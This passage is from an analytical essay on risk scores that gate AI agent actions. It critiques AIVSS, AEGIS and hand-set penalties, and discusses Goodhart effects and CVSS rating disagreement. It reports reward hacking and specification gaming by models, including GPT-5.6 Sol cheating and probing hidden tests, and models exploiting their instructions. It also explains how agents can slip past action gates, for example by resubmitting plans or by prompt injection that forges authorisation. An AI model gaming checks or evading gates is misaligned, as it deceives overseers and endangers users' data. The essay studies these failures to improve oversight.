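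Raising λ doesn't solve this. Four medium steps total 4 + 4λ and one high step totals 1 + 4λ, so the deletion's total is always lower by 3. Raising the penalty for high risk only increases the number of medium steps needed to match one high step. With a penalty of 100 and λ = 2, one high step totals 201, the same as 67 medium steps, so the deletion still has a lower total than any longer chain. In a sum, enough of one consideration can offset any fixed amount of another, which is called *compensation*. It is useful when people would accept the exchange, as they would between two sums of money, but Iyer and Babu wanted to rule this exchange out.

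They argue that the order and a wide enough gap matter more than the exact value, but this defence covers only a "bounded chain" of reversible steps. With the default settings, the chain can include at most two medium steps, because two add up to 6 and three add up to 9, the same as the high step.

Iyer and Babu also claim that changing the high penalty to 3 or 5 makes no difference if λ changes to compensate, because only the product of the two matters. This is true of paths without medium steps. With a penalty of 5 and λ at 1.6, one high step still adds 9 to a path's total, but three medium steps now add 7.8, so the path with the medium steps has the lower total. With a penalty of 3 and λ at 2.67, one high step again adds 9, but three medium steps add 11, so the path with the high step has the lower total.

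The same oversight affects their rule for choosing λ. By their formula, a safe path beats a path with one high-risk step once λ exceeds the difference in length divided by 4, which is 1.25 in the worst case they consider. If the safe path includes m medium steps, the divisor should be 4 − m. With three medium steps, λ has to be four times as large as their formula gives, and with four or more, no value of λ makes a longer safe path win.

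Iyer and Babu's experiments test the weights only lightly. At every λ they tried, the method never exposed an unauthorised high-risk tool, because a separate rule hides such tools until a trusted step has supplied the authorisation. Changing λ affected only the share of tasks the agent completed, which was 89 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 1 or more. In trials with seven language models, attackers' instructions triggered high-risk calls 25 percent of the time under a similar method without the risk rules, and never under the full method. When Iyer and Babu let the attackers' text forge the authorisation, the full method's rate also rose to 25 percent. These results are good evidence for requiring authorisation, at least on a benchmark that Iyer and Babu wrote themselves, but little evidence on whether 0, 1 and 4 are sensible penalties.

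### A score with little room to move

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system in March 2026. AIVSS scores security flaws in agents rather than individual tool calls, and OWASP recommends using the scores to help decide how much review an agent needs before release. The formula is

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M.

C is the flaw's score, from 0 to 10, under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate the severity of ordinary software flaws. F is the sum of ten factors that describe the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, interactions with other agents, and ability to modify itself.

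T, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. M, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. Scores are Critical from 9.0, High from 7.0, Medium from 4.0 and Low below that.

The expression 10 − C is the room left above the CVSS score, and the agent's factors fill part of it. For a highly capable agent they fill nearly all of it. In OWASP's example of an attacker who misuses an agent's tools, the factors add up to 9. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation, the formula reduces to

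AIVSS = 8.73 + 0.127 × C.

A one-point change in CVSS changes the result by only about an eighth of a point. This is *saturation*, where scores cluster near a limit and large differences in the input make very little difference to the score. The table below applies OWASP's formula to three flaws in such an agent.

| CVSS score of the flaw | No mitigation | Partial mitigation | Strong mitigation |
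|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 9.0, Critical | 7.5, High | 6.0, Medium |
| 5.3 | 9.4, Critical | 7.8, High | 6.3, Medium |
| 9.4 | 9.9, Critical | 8.2, High | 6.6, Medium |

In each column, all three flaws fall in the same band. Among OWASP's examples, an attack that makes an assistant give inaccurate answers has a CVSS score of 2.1, and a complete takeover of an agent and its connected systems has a score of 9.4. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so they would give both flaws the same priority in an agent like this.

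The AIVSS scores in OWASP's ten worked examples are also crowded near the top of the scale. They run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated Critical and three High, while the CVSS scores for the same examples run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands.

Some of this is deliberate. OWASP argues that an agent's powers multiply the damage a flaw can do, so when a flaw has a low CVSS score but a high AIVSS score, the team should restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the patch. That advice makes sense when the agent's powers do make the flaw worse, but all ten factors count equally, whatever the flaw. In the example with inaccurate answers, OWASP rates tools at 0 and the impact as low. The flaw still scores 7.1 because six other factors, including opacity and memory, each add a full point to F, and autonomy adds half a point.

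#### The mitigation factor

Since the part of the formula in brackets can't exceed 10, a mitigation factor of 0.67 caps every finding at 6.7, which is Medium. Partial mitigation caps findings at 8.3, so a flaw can be Critical only if its mitigations are weak or absent. Strong mitigation takes a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 down to 6.6, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor".

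OWASP set the lowest factor at 0.67 because it judged that no mitigation removes all the risk from an agent. It calls the value a "provisional anchor", reached by consensus among the designers, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work. The value was meant to stop assessors from giving too much credit for mitigation, and it limits the reduction to a third. But it also prevents a strongly mitigated flaw from ever rating High, however severe it is and however little the mitigation helps against it.

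#### Reading the bands

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores "are not interval data", so a step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in risk as a step from 9 to 10. It tells assessors not to average scores across findings and to compare severity bands rather than decimals. This is good advice, but the formula itself subtracts, multiplies and adds values that have the same problem, since a factor rated 1 isn't known to be twice as dangerous as one rated 0.5.

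The bands don't fix this, because they come from cutting the same numbers at fixed points. OWASP says that 9.4 and 9.7 are equivalent but that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful, since it crosses a boundary. It borrowed the boundaries from CVSS, although it says that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. A small judgment can therefore change the band when a score is near a boundary. In the example where an employee poisons an agent's memory, the flaw scores 8.9 and is High. If an assessor rated the agent's unpredictability at 1 instead of 0.5, the flaw would score 9.1 and be Critical.

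#### Counting twice and leaving out

In the example of tool misuse, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score because a takeover would spread to them. The same connection also helps justify the top rating for tools, identity and dealings with other agents. Counting the connection twice hardly matters there, since the score is already near its limit. Double counting matters more in an example about missing logs. The CVSS score of 5.3 already reflects them, but the agent also gets a full point for opacity because of them, which raises the final score from 7.8 to 8.3.

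Irreversibility is not one of the ten factors, although one of OWASP's attack scenarios describes an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache, deletes a root directory and causes irreversible data loss. The rubric for tools is based on how broad and powerful they are. Two agents with equally broad tools can therefore get the same rating even if one keeps a restorable copy of everything it deletes and the other deletes permanently.

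### Credits and clamps

Some additive scores also subtract points for reassuring facts. Tannenbaum (2026), in *AEGIS Risk Scoring Algorithm*, describes one of these. AEGIS is a specification for software that governs agents. It illustrates the form well, but it isn't a widely used system. The score for a proposed action is the sum of five parts:

| Part | Range of points |
|---|---|
| How far the agent lacks trust | 0 to 20 |
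| How risky the capability is | 0 to 25 |
| How sensitive the resource is | 0 to 25 |
| Environment, such as development or production | −10 to +15 |
| The agent's record | −10 to +15 |

The gate executes an action immediately if its risk score is 30 or below, adds constraints from 31 to 60, sends it to a person from 61 to 80, and refuses it above 80. Starting a new program can get the full 25 points for capability, and a database of personal data gets the full 25 for sensitivity. If a fully trusted agent with a clean record starts a new program on such a database in a development environment, the credits bring the total to 25 + 25 + 0 − 10 − 10 = 30, so the gate allows the riskiest capability on the most sensitive resource without constraints.

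That result depends on every credit, and the score is exactly at the threshold, so one more point would add constraints. The limit on escalation is a bigger problem. A fully trusted agent gets at most 5 points for lack of trust, and a clean record over at least 100 operations subtracts 10. Even with every other part at its maximum, the total is 5 + 25 + 25 + 15 − 10 = 60, so the gate would never send any of this agent's actions to a person, even in production.

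A clean record is evidence that a mistake is unlikely, but it doesn't make the mistake less severe. If risk is probability times severity, halving the probability halves the risk, which is a large reduction for a dangerous action and a tiny one for a harmless action. Subtracting 10 points lowers both scores by the same amount. Krisper similarly objects to a safety-engineering method that lowers the score of a hazard that is easier to detect, because detection doesn't make the hazard less severe.

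The worked examples in the specification don't always follow its tables. In one, a new agent with minor violations tries to read a password file in production and scores 75, so the gate refers the action to a person. That score includes 20 points for a "sensitive capability", although Tannenbaum elsewhere gives file reading 5 to 10, and 8 points for minor violations, which the table puts at 5. With the table's values, the score would be between 57 and 62, and the gate would refer the action to a person only if file reading got 9 or 10. The extra capability points also count the file's sensitivity twice, because the file already gets 25 points for being sensitive.

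AEGIS (2026) has a different formula in its protocol specification, with a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 0.30 × failures + 0.25 × distrust + 0.20 × capability + 0.15 × unusual behaviour + 0.10 × incident reports.

Each of the five inputs also runs from 0 to 10. The gate allows an action that scores 2 or below, allows it with monitoring up to 5, refers it to a person up to 8, and blocks it above 8. The score applies only to actions a fixed policy has already allowed, so a good policy could make up for a poor score.

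The thresholds are too high for the weights. The most dangerous capability adds at most 2.0 points, which on its own means immediate approval. If an agent with a middling trust score and no recent failures or incident reports takes the most dangerous action available, in a way completely unlike its past behaviour, it scores 2.0 + 1.25 + 1.5 = 4.75, and the action goes ahead without human approval. The gate can't refuse any action on the basis of the score unless more than a third of the agent's recent attempts have failed, because the other four inputs add up to at most 7. An attempt counts as failed only if the software reports a failure, so deleting the wrong database doesn't count as one if the deletion succeeds.

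In one of the same specification's test cases, a trusted user's account queries production logs at 3 a.m. and other organisations have reported two incidents. The expected score is between 5 and 8, but the formula gives at most about 3.5, even if the behaviour gets the highest rating for unusualness.

*Clamping* means replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. In AEGIS, the capability rating doubles in production and is then clamped at 10, so everything rated 5 or more gets a 10. An ordinary change and the deletion of a whole database could therefore get the same rating in production, where the difference matters most. An error in the code also replaces the production multiplier of 2 with 1.5 when a request includes deleting data, so a deletion can score lower than another production action with the same starting rating. The accompanying example uses 2 for a deletion, which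 is presumably what the designers intended.

### What calibration would cure

*Calibration* means adjusting a score to match recorded outcomes, so that actions with a predicted loss of $50 lose $50 on average. It would fix the problem of doing arithmetic on ordinal codes by replacing the codes with measured quantities. If the shop's records showed that mistakes cost an average of $2 when moving a folder and $900 when deleting a volume, four moves would cost $8 and clearly be better than one deletion. Four hundred and fifty moves would equal one deletion, but the comparison would be between average losses in dollars rather than penalties of 1 and 4.

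Some unintended trade-offs would disappear for the same reason. Others would remain because they come from the form of the rule. A plain sum like the one in AEGIS can't make a clean record matter more for dangerous actions than for safe ones, whatever the weights, so the designer would have to multiply the terms for record and danger instead. An owner who refuses to risk the order database for any amount of convenience also needs a separate rule, because with any finite weight, enough convenience would outweigh the risk.

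Calibration can reveal saturation, for example by showing that actions scored 10 have caused very different losses. But once a clamp has given two actions the same score, adjusting that score cannot separate them. Better data would not remove the AIVSS cap either. If the data justified a factor of 0.8 for strong mitigation, the cap would move from 6.7 to 8.

Double counting is easier to fix. Krisper notes that statistical methods can detect factors that are correlated or have no effect on the outcome. A model fitted to losses would divide the weight between two overlapping factors instead of counting each in full, although the fit might not show how much each contributes.

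All of this depends on suitable records, but the worst losses are rare. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 ruins the shop. A log of 1,000 deletions has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such case, and a score fitted to a log without one would make deletion look nearly harmless. A gate's own log also can't show what would have happened after the actions it blocked.

The records can also measure the wrong thing. Tannenbaum proposes lowering an action's risk score when people quickly approve it after an escalation. If they approve without understanding the request, as some Codex users did, the score will predict their approval habits instead of the losses. Krisper describes an Austrian employment office that based the weights in its job-prospects score on historical data. The score gave women lower chances than men. This reflected past outcomes and caused a public dispute about whether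 the office should use those outcomes.

When there are few records, Krisper recommends asking experts for ranges in real units, running many simulations with values from those ranges, and comparing the spread of simulated losses with what the owner will tolerate. For example, the owner might accept a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 but only a much smaller chance of losing $50,000. The ranges and limits still come from judgment, but the simulated losses can be added together, and the owner can later compare them with actual losses.

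Omitted factors are the hardest fault to fix. Suppose the shop deletes 100 volumes. Deleting the 95 that have backups costs nothing, and deleting the other five costs $10,000 each. A score that ignores backups could assign every deletion the correct average loss of $500 and still be wrong about each one. Because all the scores are the same, a threshold of $400 would stop all 100 deletions and a threshold of $600 would allow them all. Krisper considers missing factors hard to detect with any method, though regular feedback can show that a model doesn't match reality. Someone would still have to work out that backups are the missing factor.

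## How optimisation exploits a score

A risk score that ignores backups is wrong for some deletions. Such errors do more damage once an agent, a training process or a person searches for actions with low scores, because the search tends to find actions whose scores understate their risk.

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that often occur together. In the paper's basic model, a regulator who can't observe the real goal permits everything that meets a threshold on a proxy, much as a gate permits actions based on their risk scores.

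### Four mechanisms

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from random error in the score. An action with a very low score is probably safer than most, but the scorer has probably also underestimated its risk. Suppose true risk and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. An action that scores 2 points below average is then expected to be only 1 point safer than average, because error accounts for the other point. Manheim and Garrabrant say no choice of proxy avoids this, since every inexact proxy has errors.

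*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when a pattern that holds for ordinary actions fails for unusual ones. Suppose most of the shop agent's past plans were edits to product pages, and plans with fewer operations did less harm. When the agent has to free disk space, the plan with the fewest operations may be a single call that deletes the whole volume. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

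*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever made it informative. Suppose requests with long explanations have been safer because careful planning leads to both. If the owner starts giving lower risk scores to requests with long explanations, the agent may write longer explanations without planning any better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, where good answers tend to be long because they are informative, but choosing answers for their length doesn't make them better.

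*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with different goals. If the shop pays a contractor a bonus for every week in which no action needs approval, the contractor has a reason to label risky tools as safe. Manheim and Garrabrant call this sort of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

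### Choosing the lowest of ten scores

The regressional effect grows with the number of options. Suppose an agent drafts ten plans that are all equally harmful, with a true risk of 5. The scorer is right on average, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the plan with the lowest score. For n plans, the average error in the lowest score is

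−∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For ten plans this comes to −1.54, so the chosen plan has an average score of 3.46, although it is exactly as harmful as the others.

| Plans | Average underestimate for the lowest-scored plan | Chance that at least one score is too low by 1 point or more |
|---|---|---|
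| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 99% |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts rank options by estimated value. A reader of the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) compares the effect to bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder has very likely underestimated the cost.

The effect is smaller when the plans actually differ in risk, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected their original figures. If one plan is far safer than the rest, it will usually score lowest because it is safer. Errors shared by all the plans don't add to the effect. If a scorer rates every plan 2 points too low, choosing the lowest-scoring one leaves the error at 2 points.

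*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* passes on Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of the true values. With normal distributions, the adjusted score is

m + (score − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where m is the average true risk of plans of this kind, τ² is the variance of their true risk, and σ² is the variance of the scoring error. The ten plans all have the same true risk, so τ² is 0 and every adjusted score is 5. If the errors all have the same variance, the adjustment doesn't change which plan ranks lowest, but it can move that plan back above the gate's threshold. The designer needs to know how large the scorer's errors are, and few designers of hand-set scores have measured that.

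According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the goal, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the best-scoring options. A scorer that is usually nearly right but occasionally rates a disastrous action as trivial could have this problem, because most of its very lowest risk scores would be mistakes.

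### What happens to whatever the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model errors of omission, in which a person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. The robot gradually changes the world to raise the value of its objective, stopping only if it reaches a maximum.

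Their first theorem is that if a robot eventually settles on a final state, every attribute its objective omits will be at its minimum in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher value by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase something the objective includes, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

That may not be bad for the person, who may care very little about the omitted attributes. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which it is bad. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. This happens, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute matters less and less to the person. Second, the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough to be disastrous. Under these conditions, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever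 attributes the objective mentions.

For example, suppose the shop's storage volume holds 1,000 GB: 500 GB of live files, 400 GB of saved copies, and 100 GB of free space. The agent has to free space while keeping the live files intact. The gate's risk score adds 1 point for every 10 GB moved but doesn't measure whether anyone can restore the data. Moving 300 GB of live files to cheaper storage scores 30, and deleting 300 GB of saved copies scores 0. With a threshold of 20, the gate blocks the easily reversed move and allows a deletion that may be hard to reverse.

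Suppose the owner's utility is the gigabytes of free space multiplied by the gigabytes of saved copies. The numbers are invented, but multiplying them reflects that she wants some of each.

| Free space | Saved copies | Risk score | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 400 GB | 0 | 40,000 |
| 250 GB | 250 GB | 0 | 62,500 |
| 400 GB | 100 GB | 0 | 40,000 |
| 500 GB | 0 GB | 0 | 0 |

The first 150 GB of deletions help the owner, so early results would give her no reason to distrust the score. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system recommends content and the designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the objective mentions, optimising it eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

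The theorem is about optimisation that continues indefinitely, but many tasks have a stopping point. An agent told to free 150 GB would stop at the best point in the table, though only by luck, while one told to free as much space as possible would delete every copy.

#### Remedies

The simplest remedy in the paper is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. In the shop, the agent would have to leave the saved copies alone and move live files instead. The difficulty is protecting a large and mostly unknown set of attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard. (A penalty on the agent's total impact avoids the need for a list, but it can lead the agent to offset its own useful effects.)

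Another remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. Revision alone does not guarantee an improvement, because a robot might destroy a great deal of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The person's only safe choice would then be to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as it needs to for the included ones. The person can then guarantee an improvement by including the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the gain in utility per unit of the limited resource, and revising the list before much has changed.

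Combining the remedies gives the best result. At each step, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best available state.

Interactive correction works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for a person to react. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. In the model, the robot can also rebuild whatever it has used up once the person mentions it. This assumption is reasonable for advertising revenue but not for a file with no remaining copy, so interactive correction is weakest for irreversible actions.

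### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumptions about resources and ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A true objective and a proxy are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

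where J₁ is a policy's average total under the true objective and J₂ is its average total under the proxy. In other words, they disagree about which of two policies is better.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. By the same test, Iyer and Babu's penalties are hackable for any owner who prefers five reversible moves to one deletion.

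A risk score can rank individual plans in the same order as their true harms and still be exploited. Suppose three plans have true harms of 0, 4 and 10 and risk scores of 0, 6 and 10. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst plans has an average harm of 5, which is worse than the middle plan's 4, but an average score of 5, which is better than the middle plan's 6. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or treats them all alike (unless the true objective itself treats them all alike). With a finite list of policies, other unhackable pairs of objective and proxy always exist. This offers some reassurance about a gate that checks actions from a fixed menu, but little about one that checks an agent that writes its own commands.

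The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy is hackable if even one reversal exists, whether or not any agent would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict one. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy. The shop's owner could check this by comparing losses before and after the agent started planning around the score.

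### Where the pressure comes from

An agent can exploit a score without intending to. Iyer and Babu's software picks the lowest-scoring path, so it favours paths whose penalties understate their risk. An agent that submits the first plan it thinks of does not have this bias, because it does not use the score to choose between plans.

Training puts more pressure on a score than a single search does, because what the model learns carries over to later tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that revised an agent's instructions to increase its score from a language-model judge. The optimiser learned which vocabulary raised the judge's score and added it to every answer. The score improved, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The judge had also been tuned, and it agreed exactly with human labels 80 percent of the time on a small set of cases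 but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set.

Training can also go wrong when the score rewards a useful step as if it were the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate goal makes the highest-scoring policy stay at that goal forever. If the shop gave its agent a small bonus for each backup during training, the agent might learn to make backups instead of finishing the job.

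People who assign labels have their own reasons to want low scores. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol explain that an agent's software might automatically approve a tool marked as read-only, if it comes from a trusted server, but ask for confirmation before using one marked as destructive. A supplier whose customers dislike interruptions therefore has a reason to choose the milder label in doubtful cases, just as a bank that measures its own risk has a reason to prefer a model that produces low figures. Retraining the agent would not remove that incentive, but having someone other than the supplier set the label would.

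### Harm over a sequence of actions

A gate that judges actions one at a time can allow every step of a harmful sequence. The shop agent's job includes reading the customer list and sending email, but an email that contains the list is a leak. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels, which apply to one tool at a time, miss this kind of risk.

Even when the error rate per step is accurate, the risk per task can be much larger. *CORA* (2026), a gate for agents that operate mobile apps, sets its threshold to control how often a harmful step goes ahead. If harmful steps go ahead independently at a rate of 1 percent, a 50-step task has a 39 percent chance of including at least one.

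*G-CARB* (2026) instead assesses harm over everything the agent has done so far in a task. For a data leak, this means checking whether an outgoing message carries data from an earlier private read. The paper identifies two problems with judging steps separately. First, harmless steps lower the harm rate without making a leak less serious. One leak among 10 actions gives a rate of 10 percent, while one among 100 gives 1 percent. Second, two tasks can have identical scores at every step even though only one of them does harm, so no threshold on those scores can separate them.

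Some designs keep a running total of the risk from an agent's actions. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent starts with a fixed risk budget. The gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its risk fits within the remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate, so the total estimated risk of all executed actions can't exceed the original budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) extends the idea to many agents that share one budget. Its gate can block an action that the rules would otherwise allow if the action would make the agents' combined total too high.

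A risk budget catches small risks that add up, but it still depends on the estimate for each action. If reading the customer list and sending an email each score zero, an agent can leak the list by email with a total score of zero.

### Evidence that models exploit scoring

The clearest recent evidence comes from tests of how well models do tasks. The rates of exploitation in these tests may not carry over to gates, because passing the test is the model's assignment, while passing a gate is only a step towards another goal.

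In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR counted any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies as cheating. It detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

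| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and METR's tests aren't reliable anywhere near 270 hours. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

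*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for similar behaviour in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model tested exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most settings.

The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The second model exploited its instructions more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average increase across models was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. This fits the idea that models learn the habit from scored coding tasks, although some of the earlier models weren't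 capable enough to exploit the harder settings at all. Telling models not to exploit particular flaws, or letting them give up, substantially reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it.

Other results show that exploitation isn't inevitable. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no cheating on one set of mathematics problems and cheating in most runs on another task, so much depends on whether the task offers a way to cheat. It also found the selection effect in three of the four instances involving GPT models, where the agent had repeated the same procedure with different random starting points and kept the best score.

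### Hidden scores and vetoes

Designers might try to prevent exploitation by hiding the score from the agent, or by using it only to block actions and never to reward them. Hiding the score stops the agent from directly picking the lowest-scored plan, but it may not stop the agent from looking for the score.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 tasks with hidden tests, in an environment sealed so that neither the tests nor the answers could leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them. Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this, and attempts were rare on easy problems. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the model's submissions included code meant to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

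The gate's decisions also give the agent information, even if it doesn't know that a score exists. Suppose the ten equally harmful plans have a true risk of 5 and the gate allows anything that scores 4 or less. A single plan has a 16 percent chance of passing. If the agent revises its plan after each refusal, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 82 percent. A gate can limit this by counting refusals and sending the task to a person after two or three. OpenAI's rule for Codex requires the agent, after a denial, to find a materially safer route or stop. This addresses the same problem, provided that someone or something checks that the new route is safer.

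A hidden score can also influence training. If a developer rewards completed tasks and the gate blocks some of them, the model gets more reward for behaviour that the scorer misses, even though neither the model nor the developer intended to beat the gate. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer visible faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. Similarly, a drop in blocked actions after retraining could mean that the agent has become safer or that the scorer now catches less.

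When the score is used only as a veto, an agent gains nothing by pushing its score further below the threshold. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting optimisation to reduce the risks of a badly specified objective, and a veto does this to some extent. But it can't make up for a factor the score omits. In the storage example, a threshold of 20 blocks any move of more than 200 GB, and a threshold of 5 blocks any move of more than 50 GB. Deleting the saved copies scores 0, so both thresholds allow it, and the stricter one leaves the agent with fewer safe ways to free the space.

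## What long use of risk scores has shown

Most gates for agent actions are too new to have a useful record of accidents. Security teams, car makers, hospitals and banks have relied on risk scores for much longer, and some of their scores have failed in ways that a gate's score could also fail.

### Analysts who disagree: CVSS

FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains CVSS, a system for rating software flaws. OWASP built AIVSS on CVSS. In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst rates a flaw on eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how badly it damages confidentiality. A formula turns the ratings into a base score, and different analysts should get the same score for the same flaw.

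Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023) tested how consistently people score by having 196 people who use CVSS at work each rate four real security flaws. They focused on three metrics that experienced users had found difficult: *attack vector* (how an attacker reaches the flaw), *user interaction* (whether a victim has to do something) and *scope* (whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component).

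When rating scope, about 60 percent of participants said the damage stayed within the component, and 40 percent said it spread. The split was nearly the same for all five flaws the researchers compared. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

They also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs whenever someone opens the page. Under the official guidance, opening the page is user interaction, but only 58 percent of participants classified it that way. The table below applies the version 3.1 formula to such a flaw. It assumes the analysts agree on everything except user interaction: an attacker can exploit the flaw easily over the network, without an account, and does slight damage to confidentiality and integrity.

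| Does the victim have to do something? | Damage stays within the component | Damage spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5.4, Medium | 6.1, Medium |
| No | 6.5, Medium | 7.2, High |

Official guidance leads to 6.1. An analyst who differs only on user interaction gets a High.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original weaknesses again, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one weakness in a different severity band than before, and 51 of the 118 repeat ratings changed band.

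Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well people rated. People who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them, and a typical assessment takes five minutes. At least one participant worked backwards, choosing "physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. A score produced this way reflects only the analyst's overall impression.

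Wunder and colleagues picked metrics and flaws that people already argued about, so their figures probably overstate disagreement in general. But in an earlier survey they describe, Holm and Afridi selected most of the flaws at random, and 38 percent of assessments still differed in severity from the scores in the main US database.

#### The formula and its defenders

Wunder and colleagues also summarise a 2018 critique by Spring and others at Carnegie Mellon University, who objected that nothing "empirically or theoretically justified" the formula. When damage spreads, for example, version 3.1 calculates impact as

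7.52 × (I − 0.029) − 3.25 × (I − 0.02)¹⁵,

where I combines the three ratings for damage. It is hard to think of a fact about software that would show the exponent should be 15 rather than 14.

According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, the critics also argued that too many organisations treat base scores as a measure of the risk they face. FIRST itself maintains that CVSS measures severity, not risk. Even so, 56 percent of the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed used it in risk assessments, and 59 percent used it to decide what to fix first.

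A reply in the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019) blames organisations that use CVSS alone, when it is only one element of their risk. This is fair to FIRST, but a gate that compares one number with a threshold automates the same mistake.

The formula could also be defended as a summary of expert opinion. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues worked with a group of domain experts to examine whether the formula matches expert opinion. But even a perfect match would show only that the formula reproduces the experts' judgment, not that their judgment predicts damage.

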